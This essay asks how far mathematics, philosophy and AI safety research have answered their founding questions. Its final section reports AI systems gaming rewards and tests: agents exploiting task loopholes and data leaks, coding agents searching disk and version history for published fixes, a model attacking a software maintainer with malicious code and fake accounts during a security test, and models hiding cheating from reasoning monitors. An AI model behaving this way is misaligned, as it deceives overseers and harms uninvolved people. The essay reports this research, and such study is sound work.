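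An odd prime p divides x² + 1 for some whole number x exactly when p leaves remainder 1 after division by 4. For example, 5 divides 2² + 1 = 5 and 13 divides 5² + 1 = 26, but 7 divides no number of this form. The law of quadratic reciprocity, from which the 9th problem starts, leads to a rule of this type for every quadratic polynomial.

The 12th problem is about constructing numbers. Kronecker and Weber had shown that every abelian extension of the rational numbers lies inside a field generated by a number of the form e^(2πi/n). For example, if ζ = e^(2πi/5), then √5 = 1 + 2(ζ + ζ⁴). Hilbert wanted functions that would do for any other number field what the exponential function does for the rational numbers.

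Class field theory resolved much of Hilbert's 9th problem between 1920 and 1927. Teiji Takagi proved that one can classify all the abelian extensions of a number field using information inside the field. Artin's law implies that, for a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and abelian symmetries, the number of solutions modulo a prime p depends only on the remainder when p is divided by some fixed number, apart from a few exceptional primes. Takagi's proof shows that the extensions exist but doesn't give numbers that generate them, so the 12th problem stayed open.

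This success made the next question much sharper: what takes the place of remainders when the symmetries are not abelian? The polynomial x³ − x − 1 is a small example. No rule about remainders gives the number of solutions for every p. One can, however, multiply out the infinite product

q(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)… × (1 − q²³)(1 − q⁴⁶)(1 − q⁶⁹)… = q − q² − q³ + q⁶ + q⁸ − …

For every prime p except 23, the number of x from 0 to p − 1 for which p divides x³ − x − 1 is one more than the coefficient of qᵖ. For example, the coefficient of q² is −1, so there is no solution for p = 2, and the coefficient of q⁵ is 0, so the only solution for p = 5 is x = 2. The product is a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function that mathematicians had studied for very different reasons.

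In a 1967 letter to André Weil, Robert Langlands proposed that this is no accident. According to his reciprocity conjecture, the arithmetic of any such polynomial matches automorphic forms, which generalise modular forms. Artin's law is the simplest case. A companion conjecture, functoriality, predicts how automorphic forms of one type give rise to forms of another.

Mathematicians have since proved important parts of the programme. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, helped at the last step by Richard Taylor, proved enough of the correspondence for elliptic curves to establish Fermat's assertion about xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and colleagues proved a geometric version of the conjectures. Most of the original programme is still open. The number theorist Calegari (2026) judged that OpenAI's papers of October 2026 "made barely a dent" in functoriality and reciprocity, in *Mathematics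 has changed. Let’s act like it*. He added that even proving the whole programme would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

Only someone who follows the chain of questions can see that a vague question got a good partial answer and was followed by a more precise question that contains the old answer as a special case. Containing the old answer is a useful sign that the new question is a real successor, because a merely fashionable replacement rarely does so.

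### Lakatos and Laudan on progress

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a similar distinction for scientific theories in 1970. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away awkward facts after the event.

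Astronomers once adjusted Newtonian theory by supposing that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they predicted does not exist. Lakatos's distinction can be applied to problem lists by asking whether the successor questions lead to results beyond the original topic, as Langlands's questions did with Fermat's assertion, or only repair the last answer.

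Paul Feyerabend objected that the criterion has no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its members can always ask for more time, and Lakatos accepted that firm judgements are possible only in hindsight. The Langlands chain gives this objection some support, because forty years passed between Artin's law and Langlands's letter. Someone scoring the field in 1950 could have concluded that progress from the 9th problem had stalled.

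The American philosopher Larry Laudan defined progress in terms of solved problems. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he distinguished empirical problems, facts that need explaining, from conceptual ones, such as a contradiction within a theory or a clash with another accepted theory. A tradition progresses if it solves more empirical problems while reducing its anomalies and conceptual problems. This differs from counting how many problems on a list have been solved, because the difficulties a new theory creates count against it.

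Laudan counted a problem as solved if the solution met the standards of the people working on it, whether or not it was true. Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that this counts too much as progress. Some medieval scholars believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. It doesn't, but on Laudan's view an explanation that met their standards would have been progress. I see no easy reply to this objection for fields whose answers nobody can check independently.

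 Mathematics is better protected, though not completely, as Hilbert's 21st problem showed.

### Are good problems running out?

Hilbert assumed that solved problems would lead to plenty of new ones. Tao (2026) warned that this may stop being true, because good, fruitful problems are now being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". He grants that there are infinitely many possible questions, but points out that a country surrounded by ocean can still run short of drinking water. Finding the 10^10^10th digit of π, for example, would teach nobody anything. A good problem has to connect with other questions, and its difficulty has to be about right for existing methods.

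Later in the thread, Tao (2026) explains why replacements may be hard to find. In many areas, AI tools have flattened the differences in difficulty that mathematicians relied on to find promising problems. No clear new boundary has appeared between what AI can and cannot do, partly because the technology changes quickly and companies do not disclose their failures. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its full potential. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to keep good problems to themselves.

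Two days later, Tao (2026) added that the slow, playful way people solve problems has by-products that a direct AI solution leaves out, including "new targets located". He was in effect predicting that AI solutions will produce fewer successor questions than human ones did. He had already given an example on 3 September, when he worried that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it "as a source of further advances" (reposted in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026). OpenAI announced its solution within days.

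The evidence is mixed. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture soon led to further results, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far led to much less. Rankings such as djbinder's can't reveal a shortage of fruitful problems, because another problem moves up whenever one is solved. Finding a shortage would require checking whether the problems that move up are as fruitful as those they replace.

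Tao worries less about the number of problems than about their quality. In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) says that most problems at the frontier have resisted even massive computing, and that the frontier will always expand. This is consistent with his warning, because an expanding frontier can still contain few problems that anyone recognises as good.

Auffinger's essay, published two weeks after Tao's thread, does not mention the warning but contains a possible answer to it. Auffinger reports that many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics, particularly for complex data that change over time. In his examples, knot theory helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA and, in the other direction, attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift led to new classes of random processes.

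Smale's list supports him, since at least six of its 18 problems originated outside pure mathematics, in questions about the motion of planets, electric charges on a sphere, markets, industrial planning, the weather and the flow of fluids. But these questions took decades to become precise mathematical problems, and nobody knows whether other sciences can supply new ones as fast as AI systems now solve them. New sources of problems also don't remove the incentive for secrecy. Auffinger says colleagues have told him they will stop posting their papers online, and he has begun to advise his own students to be careful about sharing unfinished work.

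AI systems may also pose new problems. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes they are inherently incapable of this will be disappointed. If that is right, the scarce skill would be judging which of the many new problems deserve attention.

Mathematicians have at least begun to write new lists. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics, each with a precise statement, its motivation and references. A new list does not by itself show that new problems are replacing solved ones, since its problems may be old. But a later scorer could test Tao's warning by comparing a copy saved in October 2026 with the next list and noting when each problem on the next list was first posed.

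## Testing whether a field's founding questions have stayed the same

Mathematicians can usually tell a new question from the one it replaced, because both are precisely worded. This is much harder in philosophy. Philosophers still discuss the mind, free will and knowledge, as people did in ancient Greece, but they disagree about whether they are asking the same questions or different ones under the same topic names.

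### Chalmers's two premises

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes some progress but argues that philosophers have not converged to a large degree on true answers to their big questions. He defines convergence on an answer as the increase in agreement on it over a period, and counts it as large only if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their big questions in the same period.

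The argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not converged to a large degree on answers to their big questions.
2. If they have not converged to a large degree on answers, they have not converged to a large degree on true answers.

The second premise could be false, though it looks trivial, because "large" means large compared with the sciences. If scientists had mostly come to agree on falsehoods, philosophers could have converged more on the truth than scientists despite converging less overall. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely. Scientific theories often turn out to be wrong in detail, but he frames each question as a choice between a few broad answers, and a broad answer can still be right when many of the details are wrong.

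The first premise needs a measure of agreement. Chalmers suggests Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for comparing the judgements of different people:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often pairs of people actually disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. If chance means picking one of two answers at random, pairs would disagree half the time. A 60–40 split then gives an alpha of only 0.04, barely above the 0 that chance would give. An 80–20 split gives 0.36, and a 95–5 split gives 0.81.

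### Russell's problems a century later

Chalmers supports his first premise partly by comparing the problems on Hilbert's list with those in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*. He counted about ten clear solutions to Hilbert's problems, but says that none of Russell's has led to universal agreement and almost none has come close.

We can check some of Russell's questions against the PhilPapers surveys, in which Chalmers and David Bourget asked professional philosophers for their views. The table shows the share of respondents in 2020 who accepted or leaned towards an answer. The match is rough, because the surveys do not use Russell's wording.

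| Russell's question | His answer | Support for it in 2020 | Most popular answer in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a world that does not depend on our minds, and can we know about it? | Yes | 80% | The same |
| Can we know anything without relying on experience? | Yes | 73% | The same |
| What makes a belief true? | It corresponds to a fact | 51% | The same |
| Do qualities such as whiteness exist apart from white things? | Yes | 20% | They exist, but only in things (21%) |
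| What are we directly aware of in perception? | Sense-data, such as patches of colour, which are not the objects themselves | 5% | Perception represents objects as being a certain way (39%) |

Even 80% is not "nearly all specialists", so the strict score is zero out of five. The last row shows a kind of progress that this score doesn't count. Philosophers have almost abandoned Russell's view of perception, although they don't agree on what should replace it. Chalmers calls this "eliminative progress", and he thinks philosophers are much better at it than at establishing positive answers.

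The comparison is somewhat unfair to philosophy, because Hilbert mostly chose problems he expected mathematicians to settle, while Russell included some he thought people might never answer. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from that difference.

### Two surveys, eleven years apart

The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, put 30 multiple-choice questions to the members of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries. About 47% of the roughly 2,000 people surveyed replied. The only answer with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and we can know about it (82%). Three others passed 70%: scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it is (75%); atheism (73%); and the view that some knowledge does not rely on experience (71%). On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer had less than 60%.

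Chalmers names eight of the 30 questions as examples of ones that were already big in the past. Only two of these, about the external world and God, had an answer with over 60% support. He adds that the result about the external world is misleading, since philosophers have not agreed on the harder question of how we know about it.

A single survey can show disagreement but not a lack of convergence. Chalmers says that to measure convergence, we would need similar surveys from 1909 and 1809, along with matching surveys of mathematicians and scientists. The second PhilPapers survey, in 2020, is a small start because it repeated all 30 original questions in the same words, while adding 70 others. It covered a much wider group, and 1,785 people took part. Among these respondents, no answer to any of the original 30 questions reached 80%.

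To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at the 648 respondents from departments comparable to those of 2009. They calculated a "swing" for each answer, which for a question with two answers is half the change in one answer's lead over the other. The largest swing, 7.5 points, was away from the view that the standards for "knowing" something are the same in every context. Some of the largest swings increased agreement and others reduced it. The view that there is knowledge without experience gained 4.3 points, which widened its lead by almost nine, while the minority view that laws of nature are only regularities also gained 4.3.

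Eleven years is long enough for only a rough comparison. If philosophers settled questions at 1% a year, as mathematicians used to do with well-known conjectures, they would have settled about three of the 30 by 2020. The chance of settling none would have been about 4%. This is some evidence that philosophers are slower, although the calculation treats the questions as independent, and many are related.

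Most philosophers nevertheless believe their field advances. In 2020, 42% said there is a lot of philosophical progress, 47% said there is a little, and 4% said there is none.

### Aristotle in a modern classroom

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, defends the view of that 4%. He imagines an English-speaking Aristotle attending a physics lecture on a modern campus. Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall equally fast in a vacuum, and that an astronaut has demonstrated this on the Moon. He faints from shock, and faints again in cosmology and biology. But in a metaphysics class he understands the lecture and raises his hand to correct the professor, and in an ethics class he recognises virtue ethics, which goes back to his own work.

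The 2020 survey makes the last part of the story believable. Virtue ethics had slightly more support (37%) than either of its two main rivals, and more respondents identified with Aristotle than with any other philosopher of the past.

Dietrich also points out that physicists learn Einstein's theories from modern textbooks, not his original papers, while philosophers still study the exact words of Gottlob Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein because nobody has established whether they were right. He answers the objection that philosophers now know slavery is wrong by saying that activists and politicians brought about that change, and that philosophers still cannot agree on why slavery is wrong.

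The story shows that Aristotle would recognise the topics and some of the theories. But he could recognise a topic even if people now asked different questions about it. Dietrich admits that modern metaphysicians use kinds of logic that Aristotle could not have imagined, but he treats this as a change of style. Aristotle founded the study of logic, yet he would probably be as lost in an advanced logic class as in a physics class. Philosophy departments still teach logic, so the result depends on which philosophy class he visits.

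Dietrich explains his colleagues' belief in progress as something like anosognosia, a condition in which patients deny that they are ill. If he is right, their belief is no evidence of progress, but the diagnosis assumes that there has been no progress, which is what he wants to prove.

### Premises that opponents can deny

Chalmers's explanation for the lack of convergence begins with the methods of the different fields. Mathematicians argue from axioms and scientists from observations, and anyone who rejects these pays a high price. Philosophers mostly argue from premises that an opponent can reject cheaply. A familiar argument about free will is an example:

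1. If earlier events determine everything we do, we can never do anything else.
2. We act freely only if we could have done something else.
3. So if earlier events determine everything we do, we never act freely.

In both surveys, 59% of respondents were compatibilists, who reject this conclusion. They can deny the first premise by saying that "could have done something else" only means that we would have done it if we had wanted to. Or they can deny the second by describing someone who had no real alternative but still seems responsible for what they did. Both replies raise further difficulties, but neither is as hard to accept as rejecting an axiom of arithmetic. The debate has made the compatibilists' theory more precise, but it hasn't convinced their opponents.

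Chalmers told The Philosophers' Magazine that such arguments leave a map of possible views with holes in it, like Swiss cheese. They rule out particular versions or combinations of theories but leave plenty of room for every side.

Philosophers come closest to decisive arguments when they refute something. Chalmers's best example is Edmund Gettier's refutation of the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock may have a true and justified belief, but they don't know the time. Yet 24% of those who answered a question about this definition in 2020 still accepted it or leaned towards it. Some of them may think that a stricter account of justification rescues it, which would be another case of denying a premise.

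Chalmers thinks this explanation is incomplete because it does not account for why philosophers share so few premises. He considers seven deeper explanations, including disputes merely about words, the distance between philosophical theories and any data, and the limits of human minds. He thinks all seven may be partly right, but even together they do not fully explain the difference.

### When answerable questions leave the field

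The most popular of the seven is the one Russell had noticed. Questions leave philosophy once people can answer them, so the ones that stay are bound to lack good methods.

An invented example shows how much this can change a score. Suppose philosophers had 20 central questions in 1800. Eight moved to new sciences, which answered six of them, and philosophers answered one of the remaining 12. If we count only the questions that stayed in philosophy, the score is 1 out of 12, or 8%. If we count all 20, whichever field answered them, it is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The 35% is a better measure of whether the questions of 1800 were answerable, while the 8% is a better measure of how well philosophers have done with the questions that stayed.

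Chalmers doubts that sciences leaving philosophy explains most of the gap. Physics had already left by 1809, and he thinks other sciences have since answered only a small fraction of the big questions that were open in 1809 or 1909. Some sciences also left without answering the question that had most interested philosophers. Psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning.

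He also argues that the departure of easier questions from philosophy explains why "philosophical questions" as a group remain unanswered, but not what makes free will or consciousness so difficult. Similarly, hospitals are full of sick people because the healthy ones go home, but that does not explain what is wrong with any particular patient.

### Stoljar's reply: the topics last, but the questions change

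The philosopher Daniel Stoljar denies that the old questions are still with us. He distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic question | A whole subject | How does the mind relate to the body? |
| Big question | An important line of inquiry within that subject | Can a thing that thinks be material, if matter is nothing but extension in space? |
| Small question | A detail in the debate about a big question | Does a certain argument about the mind contain a logical fallacy? |

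The small question in the table concerns Frank Jackson's 1982 argument that some facts are not physical, because someone could know every physical fact about colour vision without knowing what it is like to see red. Critics accused him of a known fallacy. For example, Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it does not follow that she knows Clark Kent can fly. Specialists have since agreed that Jackson's argument does not make this mistake, whatever else may be wrong with it.

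Pessimists and optimists can agree that topics last for centuries and that philosophers answer small questions, but they disagree about whether philosophers answer big ones. According to Stoljar, pessimists reason that today's big questions are open and are the same as those of the past, so the big questions of the past are open too. The reasoning is valid, because if two questions are the same, they are either both open or both answered. But Stoljar denies that today's big questions are the same as those of the past. Historians still study the fall of Rome, as they did 300 years ago, and nobody concludes from this that they are stuck on one question.

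His main example is the mind–body problem as René Descartes posed it in the 17th century. Descartes argued as follows:

1. Matter is nothing but extension: length, breadth and depth.
2. We understand extension clearly, thanks to geometry.
3. We therefore know enough about matter to see that thinking is not one of its properties.
4. So the thing that thinks is distinct from the body.

Antoine Arnauld objected that our idea of the mind or the body might be incomplete, and that features we do not know about might connect them. Descartes could answer him only because of the first step, which left no room for unknown features of matter. Scientists and philosophers later rejected that step and came to think that matter fills space and has properties that geometry does not reveal. Descartes may have been right that extension alone cannot think, but it does not follow that matter cannot think.

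Stoljar concludes that philosophers have solved Descartes's problem and now face a different one. Jackson's physical facts are those that modern physics, chemistry and biology describe, along with whatever follows from them. Jackson also asks about sensations, whereas Descartes asked about thinking in general. If many other old questions had similar histories, philosophy's record would look much more like that of other fields. Stoljar calls this view "reasonable optimism".

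The essay on the Oxford University Press blog gives a more recent example. The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked how words can mean anything. He assumed that people's behaviour must fix what their words mean, but also argued that it cannot. If a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", and no amount of watching would settle which. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since rejected the assumption that behaviour alone fixes meaning, and they ask about meaning in other ways.

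By the definitions used for Hilbert's list, both problems were dissolved rather than solved, because each rested on a false assumption. They still count against the claim that philosophy always keeps the same questions. But dissolving a question may not tell us what we wanted to know. For example, philosophers learned that Descartes was wrong about matter, but they still don't know how the mind relates to the body.

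Slezak, in *Is there progress in philosophy?*, replies to Stoljar that controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the 17th century, and that Stoljar misses this because he avoids the historical evidence. Descartes's correspondence supports Slezak. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a mind without extension could move a body. In 1989 Jaegwon Kim argued that if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, there is nothing left for a separate mental event to cause. Elisabeth and Kim made very different assumptions about physics, but both wanted to know how the mind can affect the body.

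Much of the disagreement comes from scoring questions at different levels of generality. Chalmers treats the relation between mind and body as a big question in its own right, and it is plainly open. In 2020, 52% of philosophers favoured physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 32% rejected it. Stoljar thinks the same question only names a topic. But people can also want a topic question answered. Descartes presumably wanted to know whether his mind was distinct from his body, and would have kept asking even if he had learned that his definition of matter was wrong.

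### What a successor question must show

Without further conditions, almost any failure could pass as a solved problem with a successor. An ancient astrologer might have asked how planets that circle the Earth shape a person's character. Astronomers later showed that the planets circle the Sun, so today's astrologers ask instead how planets that circle the Sun shape a person's character. By Stoljar's reasoning, astrology has closed one of its big questions and moved on to another.

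A real successor question should meet four conditions:

1. Specialists accept the answer to the old question, including those whose predecessors gave other answers.
2. Someone could know the answer to the old question without knowing the answer to the new one.
3. The new question arises from the old answer, so that people had little reason to ask it before.
4. The old answer rules out some serious answers to the broader question that both belong to.

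The first three conditions follow from the definition of a successor question, and the fourth rules out mere rewording. The table applies all four to the astrologers' question, two cases from philosophy, and one from mathematics.

| Old and new question | Answer accepted? | Separate? | Arises from the answer? | Rules anything out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artin's reciprocity law, then Langlands's non-abelian version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: the new law must contain Artin's as a special case |
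| Quine on meaning, then today's questions about meaning | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes: behaviour alone does not fix meaning |
| Descartes on mind and matter, then Jackson on sensations | Yes | Yes | Partly: it also needed modern science | Very little: physicalism and dualism both survive |
| Planets circling the Earth, then planets circling the Sun | Yes | Yes | Only in its wording | No |

Quine's question does better than Descartes's, although Descartes's is much more famous. Chalmers notes that physics has made it harder to believe in a separate mind that moves matter, which would narrow the options. But many philosophers resist that conclusion, and the evidence comes from physics rather than from correcting Descartes's definition.

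Stoljar could object that the fourth condition judges a big question by its topic, which is what he warns against. An answer can be valuable even if it leaves the broader debate unchanged. The objection is reasonable, and a scorer can respect it by reporting separately whether specialists closed the question as posed and whether the answer reduced the number of serious positions on the topic. A field that often closes questions but never reduces the number of serious positions is changing its questions without getting nearer to what its researchers wanted to know.

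Stoljar also needs many examples, because he claims that philosophers have solved reasonably many of the big questions. Two good cases refute Dietrich's claim that nothing has changed, but they do not show what share of the big questions philosophers have solved, because nobody listed the big questions of 1640 and tracked them all.

### Whether philosophers should aim to agree

All these scores treat agreement among specialists as a sign of success, but Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that it isn't one in philosophy. She starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then the larger the group, the closer the majority comes to being certainly right. In a group of 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time if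 each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Smith thinks philosophers form their opinions independently enough for the theorem to apply, but sees no good reason to believe they are right more often than wrong. People tend to judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two studies, and each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Philosophers often have convictions about God or free will before they study them, so their later opinions depend heavily on those convictions.

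Training can have a similar effect. Smith cites G. A. Cohen, who observed that most of his fellow students at Oxford accepted the distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is. Most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, did not accept it. Smith says scientists have the same bias but more often have data they can use to correct it.

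This is a good reason not to treat a majority in the PhilPapers surveys as evidence of truth, but a weaker reason to excuse the lack of agreement. If the mind is either physical or not, then at least 32% of the philosophers who answered in 2020 were wrong. A community so divided does not collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do.

Smith concludes that philosophers can make progress in other ways, for example by clarifying concepts and working out the possible answers. Many philosophers would agree. In the 2020 survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 56% chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge. Chalmers accepts that understanding is valuable, but suspects that some philosophers settle for it because the truth has proved so hard to find.

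Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, asks whether agreement among philosophers would be desirable. She describes two huge communities of philosophers that each last for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the big questions and argues only about details. In the other, people never agree for long. The first community seems defective to Helton, even if nobody there has been forced to conform. She suggests this is either because an ideal philosophical community would not converge, or because our present methods are so crude that we cannot imagine good arguments leading everyone to the same answers.

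Only the first explanation defends philosophy against a low score, because under the second the score is low for a good reason. The comparison with mathematics supports the second. Mathematicians agree about nearly every established theorem, and hardly anyone finds this suspicious, because people know how the agreement came about. Helton would reply that philosophy may have different aims, and she leaves open which explanation is right.

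### A bet on consciousness

At a conference in Bremen in 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness.

The question had largely moved from philosophy to neuroscience, where researchers could run experiments on it. One of the largest experiments compared two leading theories. Global workspace theory says that we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing an important part. Integrated information theory says that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find the relevant activity mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and other researchers tested them on 256 people. Some of each theory's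 predictions were confirmed and others failed.

In June 2023, at a conference in New York, Koch conceded that no clear answer had emerged and gave Chalmers the wine. Neuroscientists had learned a good deal about which brain areas are active during conscious perception, and Koch could have argued that this work had answered the 1998 question and replaced it with a better one. The bet made that harder to argue, because its terms had been set 25 years earlier and Chalmers also had to agree on the outcome.

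The result is weak evidence of how fast the field is moving. At the old mathematical rate of 1% a year, a question has a 22% chance of being solved within 25 years, so Koch would probably have lost a similar bet on a famous conjecture. Winning would not have settled the mind–body problem either, because a dualist can accept that a particular pattern of brain activity always accompanies consciousness and still believe that consciousness is more than that activity. In the 2020 survey, 62% of respondents agreed that there is a "hard problem" of explaining why brain activity comes with experience at all.

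## What became of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

AI alignment's closest equivalent to Hilbert's and Russell's older lists of problems is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It sets out five problems in preventing accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. Other alignment researchers were posing mathematical problems at the time, but this group chose problems that people could start experimenting on straight away.

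Most of the paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | The reward leaves out things people value |
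| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, because it earns reward for seeing no mess | The reward has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers | Nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | The office differs from where it trained |

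Each problem is a question about how to prevent something, so a solution would be a method that nearly all specialists agree works. Amodei and colleagues did not say how reliable the method would have to be, but they proposed experiments for each problem. We can therefore check whether anyone ran the experiments as well as whether anyone solved the problem.

### Side effects

Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues suggested that it should lose some reward for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty depends on how far the world has moved from its starting state, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things. It seems better to compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box, because suddenly stopping would mean dropping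 it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed testing penalties for side effects in toy worlds where an agent has to move a block past many vases, and then in real environments. The following year, DeepMind researchers built a suite of toy worlds called *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one task, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. The agent's reward depends only on speed, while a hidden score also penalizes trapping the box. Standard learning algorithms earned high rewards but failed on the hidden score.

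Two penalties did better in worlds like these. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It counts the situations that an agent could have brought about if it had done nothing but now no longer can. Once a vase breaks, for example, every situation with an intact vase is out of reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It gives the agent n extra goals, which can be random, and sets the penalty for an action a in a situation s at

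(1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how much of extra goal i the agent could still achieve afterwards. Suppose one extra goal is to arrange flowers in the vase and the other is to reach the window. If breaking the vase lowers the first value from 10 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, the penalty is 5. The robot will then go round the vase unless the short cut is worth more than 5 points.

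In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner's team tested his method in larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. With only one random extra goal, agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna's team developed a related method that rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

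Research on such penalties then faded, apparently before anyone had used one in a real application. One likely reason is that both methods require estimating everything an agent could still do, which is feasible in a small simulated world but not for an agent with internet access. Many useful tasks also require large changes, and the penalties apply to wanted and unwanted changes alike.

The third reason is that language models made part of the problem look easier. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that to avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it, including things its reward doesn't cover. Language models have learned a great deal about what people value by learning to predict what people write.

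That knowledge has not been enough. In a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The case does not seem to be isolated. According to Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026), similar behaviour had by the summer of 2026 involved at least three AI labs and affected companies that had never agreed to take part.

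Researchers have dropped impact penalties, but the problem of avoiding negative side effects is still open. In 2016 the problem was mostly how an agent could work out what it shouldn't damage, such as a vase in its path, without being given a list. With language models, the harder part is getting an agent to act on what it already knows about what to avoid.

### Reward hacking

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying reward hacking with "delusion boxes", which let an agent distort its own view of the world so that it appears to be doing well. Simpler examples soon turned up. In December 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It crashed and caught fire, but still scored about 20% more than human players.

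Designers cannot remove the risk of reward hacking just by choosing an approximate reward carefully. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a reward unhackable if an agent that does better by it can never do worse by what the designer wants. They proved that when an agent can choose any strategy, including random mixtures, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all strategies exactly as the designer would, or if either the reward or the designer ranks all strategies as equal. Unlike Matiyasevich's impossibility result, which closed Hilbert's 10th problem, this one leaves the reward hacking problem open, because Amodei and colleagues asked how to keep agents from exploiting loopholes, and that might be possible even if every practical reward has some.

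Recent models often exploit flaws in how their tasks are specified. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by sending the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. Every model gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

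*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had agents build prediction models from tables of data. In one task, the same device appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up the device's typical result instead of predicting it. This raises the public score but fails on hidden data from new devices. Seven agents took such shortcuts in 57% of runs, with individual rates from 21% to 76%. Telling them not to rely on shortcuts lowered the average by only about six percentage points.

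Newer models still do this. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) asked coding models to fix bugs in large software projects. The real fixes had been public for years. Nearly all the models tried to find the published fix when honest attempts stalled, mostly on the hardest tasks. They searched the project's history, then the version-control system's raw storage, and finally the whole disk. They found nothing because Gui had removed the answers and blocked the network.

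These rates come from tests that gave agents very different opportunities to cheat, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them. They are strong evidence that the problem persists, but they do not reliably show whether it is getting better or worse.

### Penalties and cheating that spreads

Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work far better than monitoring a model's actions alone. It also found that when the monitor's verdict was part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

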